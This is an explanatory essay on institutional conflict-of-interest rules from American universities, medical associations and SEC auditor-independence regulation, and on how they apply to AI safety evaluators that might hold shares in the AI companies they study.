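# Institutional conflict-of-interest policies for organizations that hold equity in the firms they study

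## How a research organization comes to own part of a firm it studies

An institutional conflict of interest exists when the finances of a research organization, or of the people who run it, could affect its research. The standard example is a university hospital that owns shares in a drug company and tests one of that company's drugs. If the drug works, the shares gain value. The hospital's administrators choose who runs the trial, how much money and space it gets, and who monitors the patients. They may be scrupulous, but an outsider can't easily check whether the shares influenced their decisions.

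The more familiar problem is an individual conflict of interest, in which a scientist owns shares in the firm they are studying. A university can often solve it by giving the trial to a different scientist. This does not work when the university owns the shares, because the new scientist also works for the university.

American universities developed safeguards against institutional conflicts of interest, mainly for medical research and mainly through guidance that their associations published between 2001 and 2008. Nonprofits that study artificial intelligence companies now face a similar problem. A *studied firm* is a company whose products, conduct or safety an organization researches, whether or not the company pays for the research.

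### Equity and endowments

Equity is an ownership share in a company. A university that holds 500,000 of a company's ten million shares owns 5 percent of it and collects 5 percent of the proceeds if someone buys the whole company. The word also covers rights to acquire shares later. An option lets its holder buy a share at a price fixed in advance. An option to buy at $10 brings a gain of $40 once the share sells for $50, but it is not worth using while the share sells for $8. A warrant is a similar right that a company usually gives to an outsider as part of a loan, license or other deal.

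Anyone can buy shares in a public company on a stock exchange, where the price is visible all day and a holder can normally sell within seconds. Shares in a private company are illiquid, which means that holders cannot sell them quickly without pushing the price down. They must find a buyer themselves, often need the company's permission to sell, and have to guess at the value, usually from the price that investors paid when the company last raised money.

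A private company becomes public through an initial public offering, or IPO. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, held one in November 2026, and the first days of trading showed that earlier estimates had been rough. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, for Fortune, that the company had marketed its shares at $70 to $78. It priced them at $83 on November 18. They opened the next morning at $111.50 and were at $87.64 after three sessions. Many shareholders could not sell at these prices because early holders usually accept a lockup, a period after the IPO when they must keep their shares. The lockup lasts up to 180 days for most of Anthropic's holders and up to 365 for the seven cofounders.

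The 2001 *Report on Individual and Institutional Financial Conflict of Interest*, by a task force of the Association of American Universities, advises reviewers to be warier of shares the harder they are to sell, because a university's own research can affect the value of illiquid shares much more. Suppose a university owns 5 percent of a start-up and is running the trial of its only product. A good result may multiply the value of the stake, a bad one may put the company out of business, and the university cannot sell beforehand. If the university instead holds shares in a large public drug maker, one trial seldom moves the price far, and it can sell the shares the same day. But a shareholder who can sell at once can also trade on unpublished results.

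An endowment is a pool of invested assets whose returns fund an organization's work over many years. A university with $1 billion invested might spend $45 million a year and count on returns to replace it. Investors with such long horizons can hold private companies, and large American endowments hold many of them. In some years, these holdings reduce their returns. Endowments above $5 billion earned 7.8 percent a year over the three years to June 2025, against 19.7 percent for the S&P 500 index of large American companies, according to *美国大型大学捐赠基金跑赢标普500指数*, published by the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026). This was partly because few private companies were going public or finding buyers, so little cash came back to the endowments.

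### Licensing inventions

A university can become a shareholder without spending any of its endowment. GAO's *Biomedical Research* (2001), a study of five large research universities by the investigative arm of the US Congress, describes the usual process. A professor reports an invention to the university's technology transfer office, which handles patents and licenses. The office determines whether the university owns the invention and whether the invention could sell, then looks for a company to license it and pay for its development. Often no established company will take the risk. The university may then pay for the patent itself and license the invention to a start-up, perhaps one that the professor founded. Patenting and licensing a product cost $25,000 to $50,000 on average at the time. Start-ups often lacked the cash, so they paid in shares.

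The five universities earned little this way. Licensing income was between less than 1 percent and nearly 4 percent of their total research income, and in fiscal year 1999 four of them spent more on legal fees for technology transfer than they recovered through licensing agreements. Four of the five universities capped their share of a start-up at between 2 and 20 percent, and the other set its cap at 49 percent. But a single stake can be very large. In the late 1980s, one university came to hold more than 70 percent of a biotechnology start-up.

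These shares are awkward because they are so closely tied to the university's own research. The start-up depends on research that the university's staff did and may still be doing. Its shares are private, so the AAU's warning about illiquid holdings applies. The people in charge of the shares may also be in charge of research. At three of the five universities that GAO visited, the technology transfer office reported to the vice provost or vice chancellor for research. The university's investment managers eventually take over the shares. One technology transfer office kept them until the start-up went public, while other universities moved them as soon as the parties signed the license.

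### Investing the endowment

Researchers normally have no part in choosing endowment investments. Professional managers, either employees or contractors, pick them and answer to an investment committee or the board. Officials at four of the five universities in GAO's study said that most of their investigators did not know what the university owned. The AAU task force considered endowment shares a less immediate concern than shares in start-ups because most universities already had a "firewall", a rule that separates the people who make investment decisions from those who make research decisions.

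That ranking was reasonable for a portfolio spread thinly over many companies, but it is harder to defend when one holding is very large. In August 2026 Harvard's endowment disclosed a $2.2 billion stake in the rocket company SpaceX, according to Bloomberg's *Harvard fund discloses $2.2 billion stake in Musk's SpaceX* (2026), and other investors, including the University of California's investment arm, had also profited from the company. 金融界 described the stake as the largest Harvard's fund has ever held in a single public company. Some endowments also own pieces of OpenAI and Anthropic, directly or through private equity managers, who pool clients' money and invest it in private companies. A computer scientist at such a university who publishes on the flaws of those companies' models is studying a firm that the university partly owns, quite possibly without knowing it.

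### Accepting gifts of stock

Donors often give shares instead of cash, partly because under American law they don't owe tax on the shares' gain in value. The recipient becomes a shareholder when the gift arrives. It can sell the shares at once if the company is public and no lockup applies, but it may have to hold shares in a private company for years.

By 2002, the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, had noticed that universities were both investing in and accepting gifts from the companies that sponsored their research. *Protecting Subjects, Preserving Trust, Promoting Progress II* (2002), a report by the AAMC's Task Force on Financial Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Research, suggests asking whether a substantial gift from a sponsor is large enough that it might sway the oversight of research even when it is held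 in the general endowment, whether it benefits the department that will run the study, and whether an official with authority over the research helped solicit it. The task force wanted universities to identify and manage such gifts, not to stop corporate philanthropy.

A nonprofit that receives $10 million in cash from an AI company may feel grateful to the company. If it receives the $10 million in shares and keeps them, it also has a continuing financial stake in the company, because it loses money when the company does badly.

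The effect of a gift depends on who the donor is and whether the recipient gets shares or cash. Anthropic's staff can pledge shares to charity, and the company adds up to three shares for each one pledged. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock by November 2026. Some of this will pass through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that let the donor recommend grants. If the fund sells the shares and sends cash, the nonprofit that receives the grant never owns any equity. It may still hope for another grant next year, and the size of that grant will depend on the share price.

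Expected gifts are even harder to classify. Anthropic's cofounders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the IPO price, but the company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. A nonprofit that hopes for some of that money owns no equity and has nothing to report, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with the potential donors.

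### Where the American guidance came from

Most of the early worry came from the licensing of inventions, which boomed in good part because of the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980. The act let universities, nonprofit corporations and small businesses keep the patents on inventions they had made with federal money. Universities generated about 250 patents a year before the act and more than 4,800 in 1998. Over roughly the same period, according to GAO, drug companies' annual spending on research rose from $1.5 billion to $22.4 billion. Federal rules from 1995 required scientists with federal grants to disclose their financial interests to their universities, but no comparable rule covered the universities' own finances.

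By 2000 there were public allegations that conflicts of interest had led to patients being harmed in medical studies. The AAU set up a task force that March and published its report in October 2001. The report covered every field of research and both individual and institutional conflicts, though the task force was starting almost from nothing on institutional ones. The task force said it was acting partly because the government might step in if universities did not. The AAMC announced its own task force in October 2000 and divided the work into two reports. *Protecting Subjects, Preserving Trust, Promoting Progress*, published in December 2001, covered only the personal finances of researchers and other individuals. One member, the chief medical officer of the biotechnology company Genentech, declined to endorse it, mainly out of concern that it would impede innovation. The companion report,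 published in October 2002, covered the finances of institutions and their officials.

All of this was voluntary, and universities were slow to adopt policies on institutional conflicts. In February 2008 the two associations issued a joint report, *Protecting Patients, Preserving Integrity, Advancing Health*, which asked universities to adopt such policies within two years and included a model policy and case studies. An AAU official told Inside Higher Ed that the report was "far more prescriptive and detailed" than the earlier documents.

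All four documents except the AAU's concentrate on human subjects research, which is research on living people, such as a drug trial. An institutional review board, or IRB, must examine and approve each proposal for such research before work begins. The board weighs the risks to the volunteers and checks that they will understand what they are agreeing to. Most of its members usually come from the institution doing the research, although some institutions hire an independent board. Ownership troubled the AAMC so much because a hospital with shares in a drug company may employ the scientist who tests the company's drug, the dean who supervises the scientist, and most of the board that is supposed to protect the patients.

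### The same question for AI safety organizations

AI safety nonprofits study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some of them are third-party evaluators, organizations outside an AI company that test its models or review its safety practices. They have few inventions to license, so they are more likely to acquire shares through gifts or through an endowment, their own or a funder's. The amounts they might receive grew suddenly in late 2026. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) expected the IPOs of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organizations in the world. OpenAI was still private when Anthropic filed for its IPO in October (Primack, 2026, *Anthropic files for its IPO*), so a gift of OpenAI shares at that point would have been private stock. That month Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new fund that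 may make large donations to nonprofits (Anthropic, 2026, *Investing in the public benefit*). Most of its employees' shares stay locked up until spring 2027, but charities were already preparing for the money (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Associated Press). An evaluator that kept such shares could lose money by reporting that a model is dangerous. Most tests of AI models involve no human subjects, so an IRB usually would not review the arrangement.

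Universities have tried declining the research, separating investment staff from researchers, leaving the choice of investments to outside managers, and disclosing what they own. Which of these safeguards works depends on the kind of holding. Researchers can remain unaware of what an outside manager buys for the endowment, but they can hardly avoid knowing about a colleague's start-up or a gift reported in the newspapers.

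## What counts as an institutional conflict of interest

The AAMC's Task Force on Financial Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Research wrote a two-part definition in 2002, and the joint AAMC and AAU report of 2008 kept both parts. Under this definition, an institution may have a conflict whenever its own financial interests, or those of an official acting on its behalf, might affect or "reasonably appear to affect" how it conducts, reviews or oversees human subjects research. A hospital that owns no shares in the maker of a drug it is testing can therefore still have a conflict if its dean of research owns some.

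Both kinds of conflict have caused scandals. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, describe one at the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital that had financial ties to the maker of a heart surgery device. The hospital used the device and its surgeons promoted it, but nobody told patients about the conflicts. The hospital's board later adopted new policies. In 2008 the chair of psychiatry at Emory University resigned from that post after congressional investigators reported that the chair had failed to disclose payments from industry.

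The AAU had used a wider definition in 2001. It covers every field of research and includes the finances of trustees, individual departments and affiliated foundations, which are separate legal bodies that hold money for a university. A foundation is exempt if it only pays for a project and keeps no direct financial interest in it. The definition is narrower in that it applies only when the company has a financial interest in a particular faculty research project.

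### What "reasonably appear" means

Both definitions depend on what a sensible outsider would think, not on evidence that money changed a decision. Such evidence would be hard to find, since a hospital that gives a study little laboratory space can always cite other reasons. The University of Minnesota's *Individual Conflicts of Interest* (2024) applies a similar test to its staff, under which a conflict exists when "an independent observer might reasonably question" a person's objectivity.

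The word "reasonably" excludes far-fetched suspicions. If a university with a $10 billion endowment owns $5,000 of a drug maker's stock through an index fund, it has a financial interest in the company, but few people would believe that it would distort a trial for that amount. If the university owned 20 percent of a start-up with a single product, most people would wonder whether it had distorted a trial of that product, even if everyone involved behaved perfectly.

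Rules for individual researchers often set a higher threshold for a conflict. Under Washington University's *Conflicts of Interest*, a researcher has a financial conflict when an interest "could directly and significantly affect" the design, conduct or reporting of research. This wording matches the federal regulations for medical research grants. A lower threshold for institutions is defensible because a university can assess a researcher's shares with some detachment but has an incentive to conclude that its own shares have no significant effect on research.

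### Why a dean's shares are an institutional matter

Most personal holdings remain an individual matter. But some officials have authority "so pervasive", or responsibility for research "so direct", in the AAMC task force's words, that their finances become a problem for the whole institution.

If a junior researcher owns $30,000 of stock in a company whose device she wants to test, the university can give the study to a colleague who owns none. That doesn't help if the dean owns the stock, because anyone who runs the study will depend on the dean for promotion and laboratory space, and may well guess which result the dean would prefer. The task force worried about a related trick, in which a senior professor with shares in the sponsor puts a junior colleague in charge of the study on paper to avoid disclosing those shares.

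Whether someone counts as an institutional official depends more on authority than on title. The head of a laboratory may count at one university and not at another, depending on how independently the scientists work. The policy on institutional conflicts at Washington University in St. Louis (2009, last revised in 2024) names senior officers such as the chancellor and the deans. It also covers roles with the final say over both faculty careers (appointments, salaries and promotions) and research resources (such as laboratory space, equipment and shared staff). A department chair who approves promotions but does not control resources would not meet this test.

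### Triggers for formal review

A university may have thousands of financial ties, and it can't investigate them all. The AAMC task force therefore listed circumstances that always require a closer look. The 2008 report kept that list and added gifts, which the 2002 report had placed in a second group of relationships that might need scrutiny. The triggers are:

- The university is entitled to royalties from sales of the product under study.
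- It has obtained equity of any value, through licensing, in a private company that sponsors the research.
- It has obtained more than $100,000 of equity, through licensing, in a public company that sponsors the research.
- An official with direct responsibility for the research has a significant financial interest in the sponsor or the product.
- The university has received a substantial gift from a sponsor or potential sponsor.

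When a trigger is met, a committee must look into the facts, starting from a presumption against allowing the research. Meeting a trigger does not prove that there is a conflict. The 2002 report applied its triggers even to universities that had fully separated their investment staff from their researchers, because the task force thought these particular ties could still look bad.

The rule for private companies has no minimum because their shares have no reliable price and one successful trial can multiply their value. Options and warrants count too. For public companies, Washington University uses the current share price. The task force wanted the AAMC to reconsider the $100,000 threshold periodically. The university still uses it, so inflation has made the test stricter. It was already strict for a rich institution, since $100,000 is 0.01 percent of a $1 billion endowment.

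The limits for officials are much lower. The 2002 report took them from the AAMC task force's 2001 guidelines for individual researchers, which set the limits at $10,000 of public stock or 5 percent of the company. Any equity in a private company counts, as do fees and other payments of more than $10,000 a year. A seat on the sponsor's board counts even if it is unpaid, but shares held through a diversified mutual fund do not. Stricter limits make sense for officials because $50,000 may be a large part of a dean's savings, and the dean would personally keep any gain.

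The gift trigger has no dollar threshold, so the committee has to judge whether a gift to the general endowment is large enough to matter. A $1 million gift to a $5 billion endowment adds 0.02 percent, which most deans would never notice, but a $500 million gift adds 10 percent, and the president would probably hesitate to approve a study that could embarrass the donor.

### Why most endowment holdings fall outside the triggers

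Both equity triggers apply only to shares that the university obtained "through its technology licensing activities or investments related to such activities". If a university licenses a patent to a start-up in exchange for 3 percent of its shares, the trigger applies. It presumably also applies if the university then buys more shares to keep its 3 percent. But if the endowment's managers buy $50 million of a drug company's stock on an exchange, and the university tests that company's drugs, neither trigger applies.

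A $150,000 stake from a license requires a formal review, while a holding like Harvard's $2.2 billion of SpaceX would not, even if SpaceX sponsored a medical study at Harvard. Officials' holdings can trigger a review however they were acquired, so a dean who buys $12,000 of the drug company's stock through a broker has to go through one, even though the university's $50 million stake does not require it.

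The distinction presumably exists because most endowments have firewalls, which licensing offices often lacked. But the general definition has no licensing condition, so a very large endowment holding can still be an institutional conflict, and a university that checks only the triggers will miss it.

Donated shares can also escape review. Because they don't come from licensing, the equity triggers don't cover them. The gift trigger covers gifts from a company that sponsors research or may do so, but not personal shares given by a founder or employee. An AI safety nonprofit that followed the triggers literally could accept $20 million of Anthropic stock from an Anthropic employee, keep it, and test Anthropic's models without any review. The triggers would also not cover this case because they apply only to human subjects research, and because the 2002 wording limits the equity triggers to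 companies that sponsor the research. Many of the companies that AI safety organizations study do not pay for the work.

### How three universities define it today

The University of Minnesota's *Institutional Conflict of Interest*, amended in October 2025, defines the term much more broadly than the AAMC does. The definition covers teaching, public outreach and the university's reputation as well as research. A conflict may arise when a vendor gives the university a gift or when the university invests in a company it does business with, and the definition does not limit those investments to licensing. University lawyers must also assess commercial deals worth more than $2 million before serious talks begin.

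In practice, the university checks less than the definition covers. Its compliance staff regularly review royalties, gifts, purchases and industry-funded research, but not the university's investments. The investment office must, however, consult the conflict panel before it votes the university's shares.

Washington University's definition covers all research, including social science. Its committee reviews officials' interests for every kind of research, but it reviews the university's own interests only when the research involves human subjects. For example, if a professor tests a company's software without human subjects, the committee would review the case if a dean owned shares in the company, but not if only the university did.

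The policy also excludes any equity that the university's investment management company manages. Unlike the AAMC's condition, this exclusion depends on who manages the shares rather than how the university acquired them. The policy therefore covers donated shares that another office holds. But start-up shares that the university acquired through a license are no longer reviewed once the investment company takes them over, even though the university's interest in the start-up has not changed.

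The University of Southern California's *Institutional Conflict of Interest in Research* (2009, revised 2025) defines a conflict as a situation in which the university's finances, such as its investments in a company, "have the potential to cause bias" in research. The policy also covers unfunded projects, and its typical case is a study that benefits an outside company by testing its product, which is close to what AI evaluators do. Ordinary conflicts only have to be disclosed, but a "significant" conflict stops the research unless there are compelling reasons to proceed. A conflict is significant only if the research involves human subjects and the university has licensing income, private equity of any kind, or public equity that came from licensing, so a large endowment holding in a public company can be a conflict but never a significant one.

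The table compares the holdings that can lead to a formal review of a human subjects study.

| Policy | Institution's private equity | Institution's public equity | Official's public equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAMC task force | Any value, if from licensing | More than $100,000, if from licensing | More than $10,000 or 5% |
| University of Minnesota | No minimum given | No minimum given | More than $10,000 or 5% for most officials |
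| Washington University | Any value, unless its investment company manages it | $100,000 or more, unless its investment company manages it | $50,000 or more, or above 5% |
| University of Southern California | Any value | Any value, if from licensing | No figure; officials with a direct interest must withdraw |

### Hard cases

Suppose an organization owns $90,000 of stock in a public company that it studies. This is below the AAMC's limit, so it doesn't trigger an automatic review, even if the stock came from a license. But a favorable study could raise the stock price by the roughly 11 percent needed to cross the limit. The holding is trivial to a large university, but it would cover more than two months of spending at a nonprofit with a $500,000 annual budget. A small organization should treat it as a conflict under the general definition, even though it is below the limit.

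By contrast, one share of a start-up may be worth $3, and no reasonable observer would think that it could influence a university. Yet if it came from a license, it meets the AAMC's trigger, which has no minimum. Covering such trivial cases is worthwhile if the committee can deal with them quickly, because the rule spares everyone from arguing about what private shares are worth. Washington University allows its staff to handle some low-risk cases with standard conditions. Minnesota sets a minimum for officials outside medicine and certain federally funded research. It counts their private shares only above $10,000 or 5 percent of the company, so somebody has to estimate the shares' value.

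Pledged gifts are harder to classify. The AAMC's gift provision covers gifts that an institution "has received", so a promise of $10 million next year does not count. Yet the same guidance counts payments that an official expects within the next twelve months, and there is no good reason to count expected money for an official but not for an institution. A pledge that the donor can revoke may even influence the recipient more than a gift already received, because the recipient can still lose it by publishing something the donor dislikes. Minnesota's definition fits pledges better, since it includes financial relationships that "may bring financial gain". A specific pledge from a studied firm should count, but a vague hope of a donation should not, because almost every nonprofit hopes for donations from almost everyone.

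An organization may also have a conflict if it owns shares in a competitor of the studied firm. An evaluator with Anthropic stock might gain from a harsh report on an OpenAI model if customers switched to Anthropic as a result, or lose if the report made investors nervous about AI companies in general. The AAMC's equity triggers cover only the sponsor, although the task force's guidelines for individuals, issued a year earlier, had addressed competitors. Under those guidelines, a researcher's shares in a competing company counted if the researcher actually knew that the study would reasonably appear to affect that company's finances. Minnesota's policy covers companies whose commercial interests may be affected by human subjects research, which would include many competitors. The broader approach is more sensible for AI, where a few companies compete so closely that a report on one often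 has implications for the others.

Free use of a company's products can also create a conflict, even if the organization holds no shares in the company. The AAMC's gift provision includes gifts in kind, meaning goods or services instead of money. When an AI company gives researchers free access to a model, the purpose of the access matters. An evaluator needs access to an unreleased model to test it, just as a hospital needs a supply of a new drug to test it. The 2001 guidelines exempted payments for the reasonable costs of a study if the research agreement specified them, and access for testing looks similar. But if the company also gives a nonprofit evaluator, say, $200,000 of free computing for other projects, that is a gift. A nonprofit that would have to cancel those projects without the gift has a reason to avoid offending the company.

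## Presumption against the research, or a ban on the holding

A university with an institutional conflict can end it by giving up the financial interest or by leaving the research to someone else. For studies with human subjects, the AAMC and the AAU advise universities to do one or the other, unless a committee finds compelling circumstances and approves a management plan, which is a written set of conditions for going ahead. The rule for American financial auditors is stricter, because they may not own any shares in a company they audit and no committee of their own can grant an exception.

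### A default answer of no

The AAMC's default is a rebuttable presumption, which means the committee assumes that the university should not do the research unless the people who want to do it show why it should. If the arguments on both sides look equally good, the committee rejects the research. If critics instead had to prove that a conflict would distort a study, they would nearly always lose.

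The presumption applies only while the university keeps the financial interest, so a university that sells its shares can do the research without special permission. A university that keeps them can still take part in two ways, according to Relias Media's *AAMC issues its guidelines concerning financial COI*, a summary of the 2002 report. It can join a trial that runs at several hospitals, as long as it is not the primary site, or the committee can approve research that is at an early stage and needs the expertise of the university's own researchers.

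The AAU task force had taken a similar position in 2001 on researchers' personal interests in human studies, saying universities should generally not allow them. It was less strict about institutional conflicts, advising universities to always disclose them, manage them in most cases, and prohibit an activity when necessary to protect the public or the university. It reasoned that problems usually come from a university hiding a conflict or failing to assess it, and rarely from the conflict itself.

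### From the first report to the final decision

The 2008 joint report turned the presumption into a procedure that universities could copy. The procedure begins when someone, normally the technology transfer office in a licensing case, reports the financial interest. A preliminary review then establishes whether the interest meets a trigger for formal review and which studies it could affect. If the university earns royalties on a drug that nobody there is testing, the case can end at this point.

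Otherwise the matter goes to the institutional conflict of interest committee. The model committee has at least seven members, including at least two from the public, and a quorum of four, including one public member. According to Relias Media's summary, the AAMC wanted senior people with relevant expertise who were outside the direct line of authority over human subjects research, so a law professor might qualify but the vice president for research would not.

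The public members have less power than one might expect from these numbers. Three employees and one public member make a quorum, and if the committee decides by majority, the three employees can approve a study over the public member's objection. When all seven members attend, the employees can win five to two. The public members can block a decision only if both stay away. Still, employees may be less willing to make a weak argument in front of an outsider.

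The committee weighs six factors: the nature of the research, the size of the financial interest, how closely the interest is related to the research, how much the results could affect its value, the risk to human subjects, and how well the university could manage the conflict. It also asks whether the university is uniquely qualified to do the work, perhaps because of its researchers' experience, its equipment or its patients. If the committee finds the circumstances compelling, it draws up a management plan and sends its recommendation to the president or the board for a final decision.

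### An invented case

Suppose a university licensed a retinal implant to a start-up in exchange for 8 percent of its shares. Investors last valued the company at $50 million, so the university's stake is worth about $4 million on paper. The start-up now wants to test the implant in people for the first time, in 12 nearly blind volunteers at the university's eye hospital. Three surgeons there have spent six years implanting it in animals, and nobody else has done the operation.

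The technology transfer office reports the shares. The preliminary review is short, because licensed equity in a private sponsor is one of the triggers. The committee then considers the factors:

- **Nature of the research.** This is a small, early trial to find out whether surgeons can implant the device safely. Later trials would probably expose a mistaken result before many patients received the implant. This counts in the trial's favor.
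- **Size of the interest.** The stake adds little to the university's $3 billion endowment. But if the trial went well and a larger company bought the start-up for $500 million, the university could receive as much as $40 million.
- **Relation to the research.** The implant is the start-up's only product, so the connection could hardly be closer.
- **Effect on the interest.** A good result could multiply the value of the shares, and a serious injury to a volunteer could make them worthless.
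- **Risk to the volunteers.** Eye surgery can cause infections, and volunteers who can still tell light from dark could lose that ability.
- **Prospects for management.** The university can't sell private shares quickly. It can, however, let outsiders make the decisions that money is most likely to distort, such as whether a volunteer is healthy enough for surgery and whether to stop the trial.

Four of the six factors count against the trial, so the university needs strong evidence that it is uniquely qualified. The committee should check the surgeons' claim independently, for example by asking an eye surgeon at another university how long it would take to train a new team. The trial can move to another hospital if training would take six weeks, but if it would take two years, moving the trial would mean either a long delay or an inexperienced team that would put the volunteers in more danger.

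Suppose the answer is two years, and the committee recommends going ahead. Its management plan might require a doctor from another hospital to choose the volunteers, explain the risks and tell them about the university's shares. Outside experts would monitor the results and could stop the trial, and a statistician elsewhere would analyze the data. The university would promise not to trade the shares until it had published the results. If the surgeons own shares, they have individual conflicts that need a separate review. The president would normally approve the plan, but the trustees should decide if the president sits on the start-up's board.

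The answer changes when the start-up plans a second trial, with 600 patients at 20 hospitals. By then other surgeons have learned the operation, so the university is no longer uniquely qualified and should not lead the trial. It could still take part as a smaller site with 30 patients. Suppose the implant works in half of all patients, but the university's doctors report that it worked in all 30 of theirs. The overall reported success rate would rise only from 50 to 52.5 percent, and the university's results would look suspicious next to those of the other hospitals. The lead hospital could bias the result much more, because it usually has more influence over the trial's design and analysis.

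### The rule for financial auditors

An auditor checks a company's accounts so that investors don't have to take the company's word for them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, sets independence standards for auditors of public companies. According to a 2019 SEC release, this is because public faith in a company's financial statements depends on whether people see the auditor as independent. An auditor who only looks biased can therefore do much the same damage as one who is biased.

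Rule 2-01 of the SEC's Regulation S-X (SEC 2021) sets a general standard for accountants that resembles the AAMC's definition of a conflict. An accountant fails the standard if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the accountant could not be impartial. The rule also lists relationships that automatically disqualify an accountant, such as having "a direct financial interest or a material indirect financial interest" in the client at any point during the audit and the wider professional engagement.

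An accounting firm is not independent if it has any direct investment in a client it audits, even a single share, bond, or option. The same rule covers the people who work on the audit, their supervisors, certain colleagues, and the immediate families of all of them. A partner in a distant office with no role in the audit may own some of the client's shares, but the firm loses its independence if that partner reports owning more than 5 percent of the company.

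An accountant's investment in a client through a fund is direct if the accountant controls the fund or takes part in its investment decisions. It is also direct if the fund is not legally a diversified investment company and has at least 20 percent of its money in the client. Suppose an accounting firm invests in a $10 million private fund and has no say in what the fund buys. If the fund holds $2 million of a client's shares, the firm has a direct investment and cannot do the audit. If the fund holds $1 million, the investment is indirect and is banned only if it is material, which roughly means large enough to matter. Rule 2-01 gives no dollar figure for materiality. It exempts individuals who own 5 percent or less of a diversified fund, so an auditor can keep retirement savings in a mutual fund that owns some of the client's shares.

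The rule allows some time to sell. An accountant who receives a client's shares as an unsolicited gift or an inheritance must dispose of them as soon as practicable, and no later than 30 days after learning of them and gaining the right to sell. A firm may also take on an audit client whose shares it owns, provided it did not audit the company the year before and disposes of the shares before it signs the engagement letter or begins any audit work. But the rule makes no exception for a firm with rare expertise. Under a rule like this, the university in the example would have to dispose of its 8 percent stake before the trial began. If it couldn't find a buyer and would not give the shares away, the surgeons could not take part in the trial.

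The SEC has softened other parts of the rule but kept the ban on direct investments. Its *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020) describes amendments to the treatment of affiliated companies, loans and business relationships, which were meant to focus the rule on the relationships most likely to threaten an auditor's objectivity.

### Does rare expertise justify keeping the shares?

The argument for managing conflicts has three premises. The first is that some research is valuable and only a few people can do it well. The second is that these people often work at a university with a stake in the outcome, because the discovery that made them experts also gave the university something to license. If so, a ban would exclude the best-qualified team. The third is that a management plan can reduce the risk of bias to the point where excluding the team would do more harm. The AAU and the AAMC argued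 along these lines in a letter to the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research. They wanted management "commensurate with the level of risk" and emphasized the value of "principled relationships with industry".

The first two premises are plausible for a new surgical device, but they only show that the university should keep its surgeons on the trial. It could give up its shares and run the trial with the same surgeons. To defend keeping the shares while running the trial, the university also has to show that it can't reasonably give them up.

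A university can sometimes justify keeping its shares in a start-up while it studies the company's product. Few investors want to buy 8 percent of a start-up just before a risky trial. The university could return the shares for nothing, but if it expected to do this every time, it would have less reason to license inventions to start-ups, and some of those inventions might never reach patients. These reasons rarely apply to shares that the endowment's managers bought on a stock exchange, because the university can sell those in a day and buy something else, usually at little cost.

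The premise about management plans is harder to judge. A plan can let outsiders decide whether to stop a trial, but the surgeons still know who employs them. It is also hard to tell whether a plan worked, because good results may be due to an effective implant or to bias the plan failed to prevent, and other researchers may need years to find out which.

### Can a university judge its own conflict?

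The strongest argument for a ban is that most members of the committee that decides whether the university may keep both its shares and its research work for the university. Even honest members will be inclined to believe that their own surgeons are exceptional, and if they judge the case correctly, an outsider still has little reason to trust them. A ban leaves them less to judge, since it is much easier to establish whether a university owns shares than whether its surgeons are irreplaceable.

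Some evidence suggests that these judgments leave a lot of room for discretion. At a workshop in January 2001, campus experts worked through seven cases of individual conflicts. The AAU reported that nearly all campuses would have treated some of the cases the same way but would have differed on others. The experts were discussing case studies, so presumably none of them stood to gain from the answer. A committee with $4 million at stake can use that discretion to choose the profitable answer, perhaps without noticing.

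Critics also thought that the model policy gave committees too little direction. The blog post *AAMC Policy on Institutional COI* (2008) judged it better than nothing but called its definition of a conflict "impossibly broad". According to the post, the definition misses the ethical point that money can conflict with a university's duty to protect its research and its subjects. This objection has little force when a case meets one of the specific triggers, but more when the committee has only the general definition. Almost any financial interest could then count as a conflict, and the committee must decide for itself which ones are serious.

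A ban still requires judgment about whether an indirect investment is material, and someone has to check that people obey it. A large accounting firm, for example, must track investments by thousands of employees and their families. *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022), a critique published by the Texas society of accountants (TXCPA), faults the SEC's recent changes for ignoring whether firms were complying adequately with the standards they already had.

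A ban on holding shares also leaves other kinds of financial dependence in place. Companies pay their own auditors, so an auditor with no shares still has a reason to keep the client happy. The SEC accepts this arrangement within limits. *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence*, by SEC staff, warns that an auditor owed substantial fees for a long time may appear to have a direct interest in how well the client does.

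Medicine has the same problem. The National Academies describe a National Kidney Foundation project that wrote guidelines for treating kidney disease. Amgen, its founding and primary sponsor, makes epoetin, a drug that raises hemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood. The project recommended a higher hemoglobin target, which meant higher doses of epoetin and more sales for Amgen. A rule against owning Amgen shares would not have prevented the sponsorship.

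A ban does less harm in auditing than it would in medicine. If an accounting firm owns shares in a company, the company can usually hire a different firm with little loss to investors, whereas patients may lose a great deal if the only surgeons who can perform an operation have to withdraw. Investors mainly want auditors to give an opinion they can trust, so an audit by a firm with a stake in the client is of little use to them even if the firm did the work perfectly. A medical trial can produce a useful new operation even if other researchers have to repeat the trial before anyone fully believes the results. An organization whose main product is its judgment of companies, such as an AI evaluator, is more like an auditor than a medical researcher.

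### Bringing in outsiders

Defenders of the committee system can reply that a university doesn't have to judge itself alone. The model committee includes public members, but they are a weak check if the university chooses them and they depend on its employees to explain the science. An outside institutional review board is a stronger check because its members don't depend on the university for promotion and can refuse to let a study begin. The AAMC suggested that committees consider hiring such a board for a second level of review. But the board's main job is to protect the volunteers, so it might approve the retinal implant trial as safe enough without asking whether another hospital could do it. It may also hope that the university will hire it again.

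An outside reviewer is most convincing when the organization under review neither chooses nor pays it. The SEC fills this role for auditors and can reject an audit firm's own view that it is independent. But under the 2008 procedure for universities, the university's own president or board makes the final decision.

Requirements for outside review can also be short-lived. In 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises American auditors, adopted a rule requiring the largest audit firms to employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control systems. It later proposed to rescind that requirement, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

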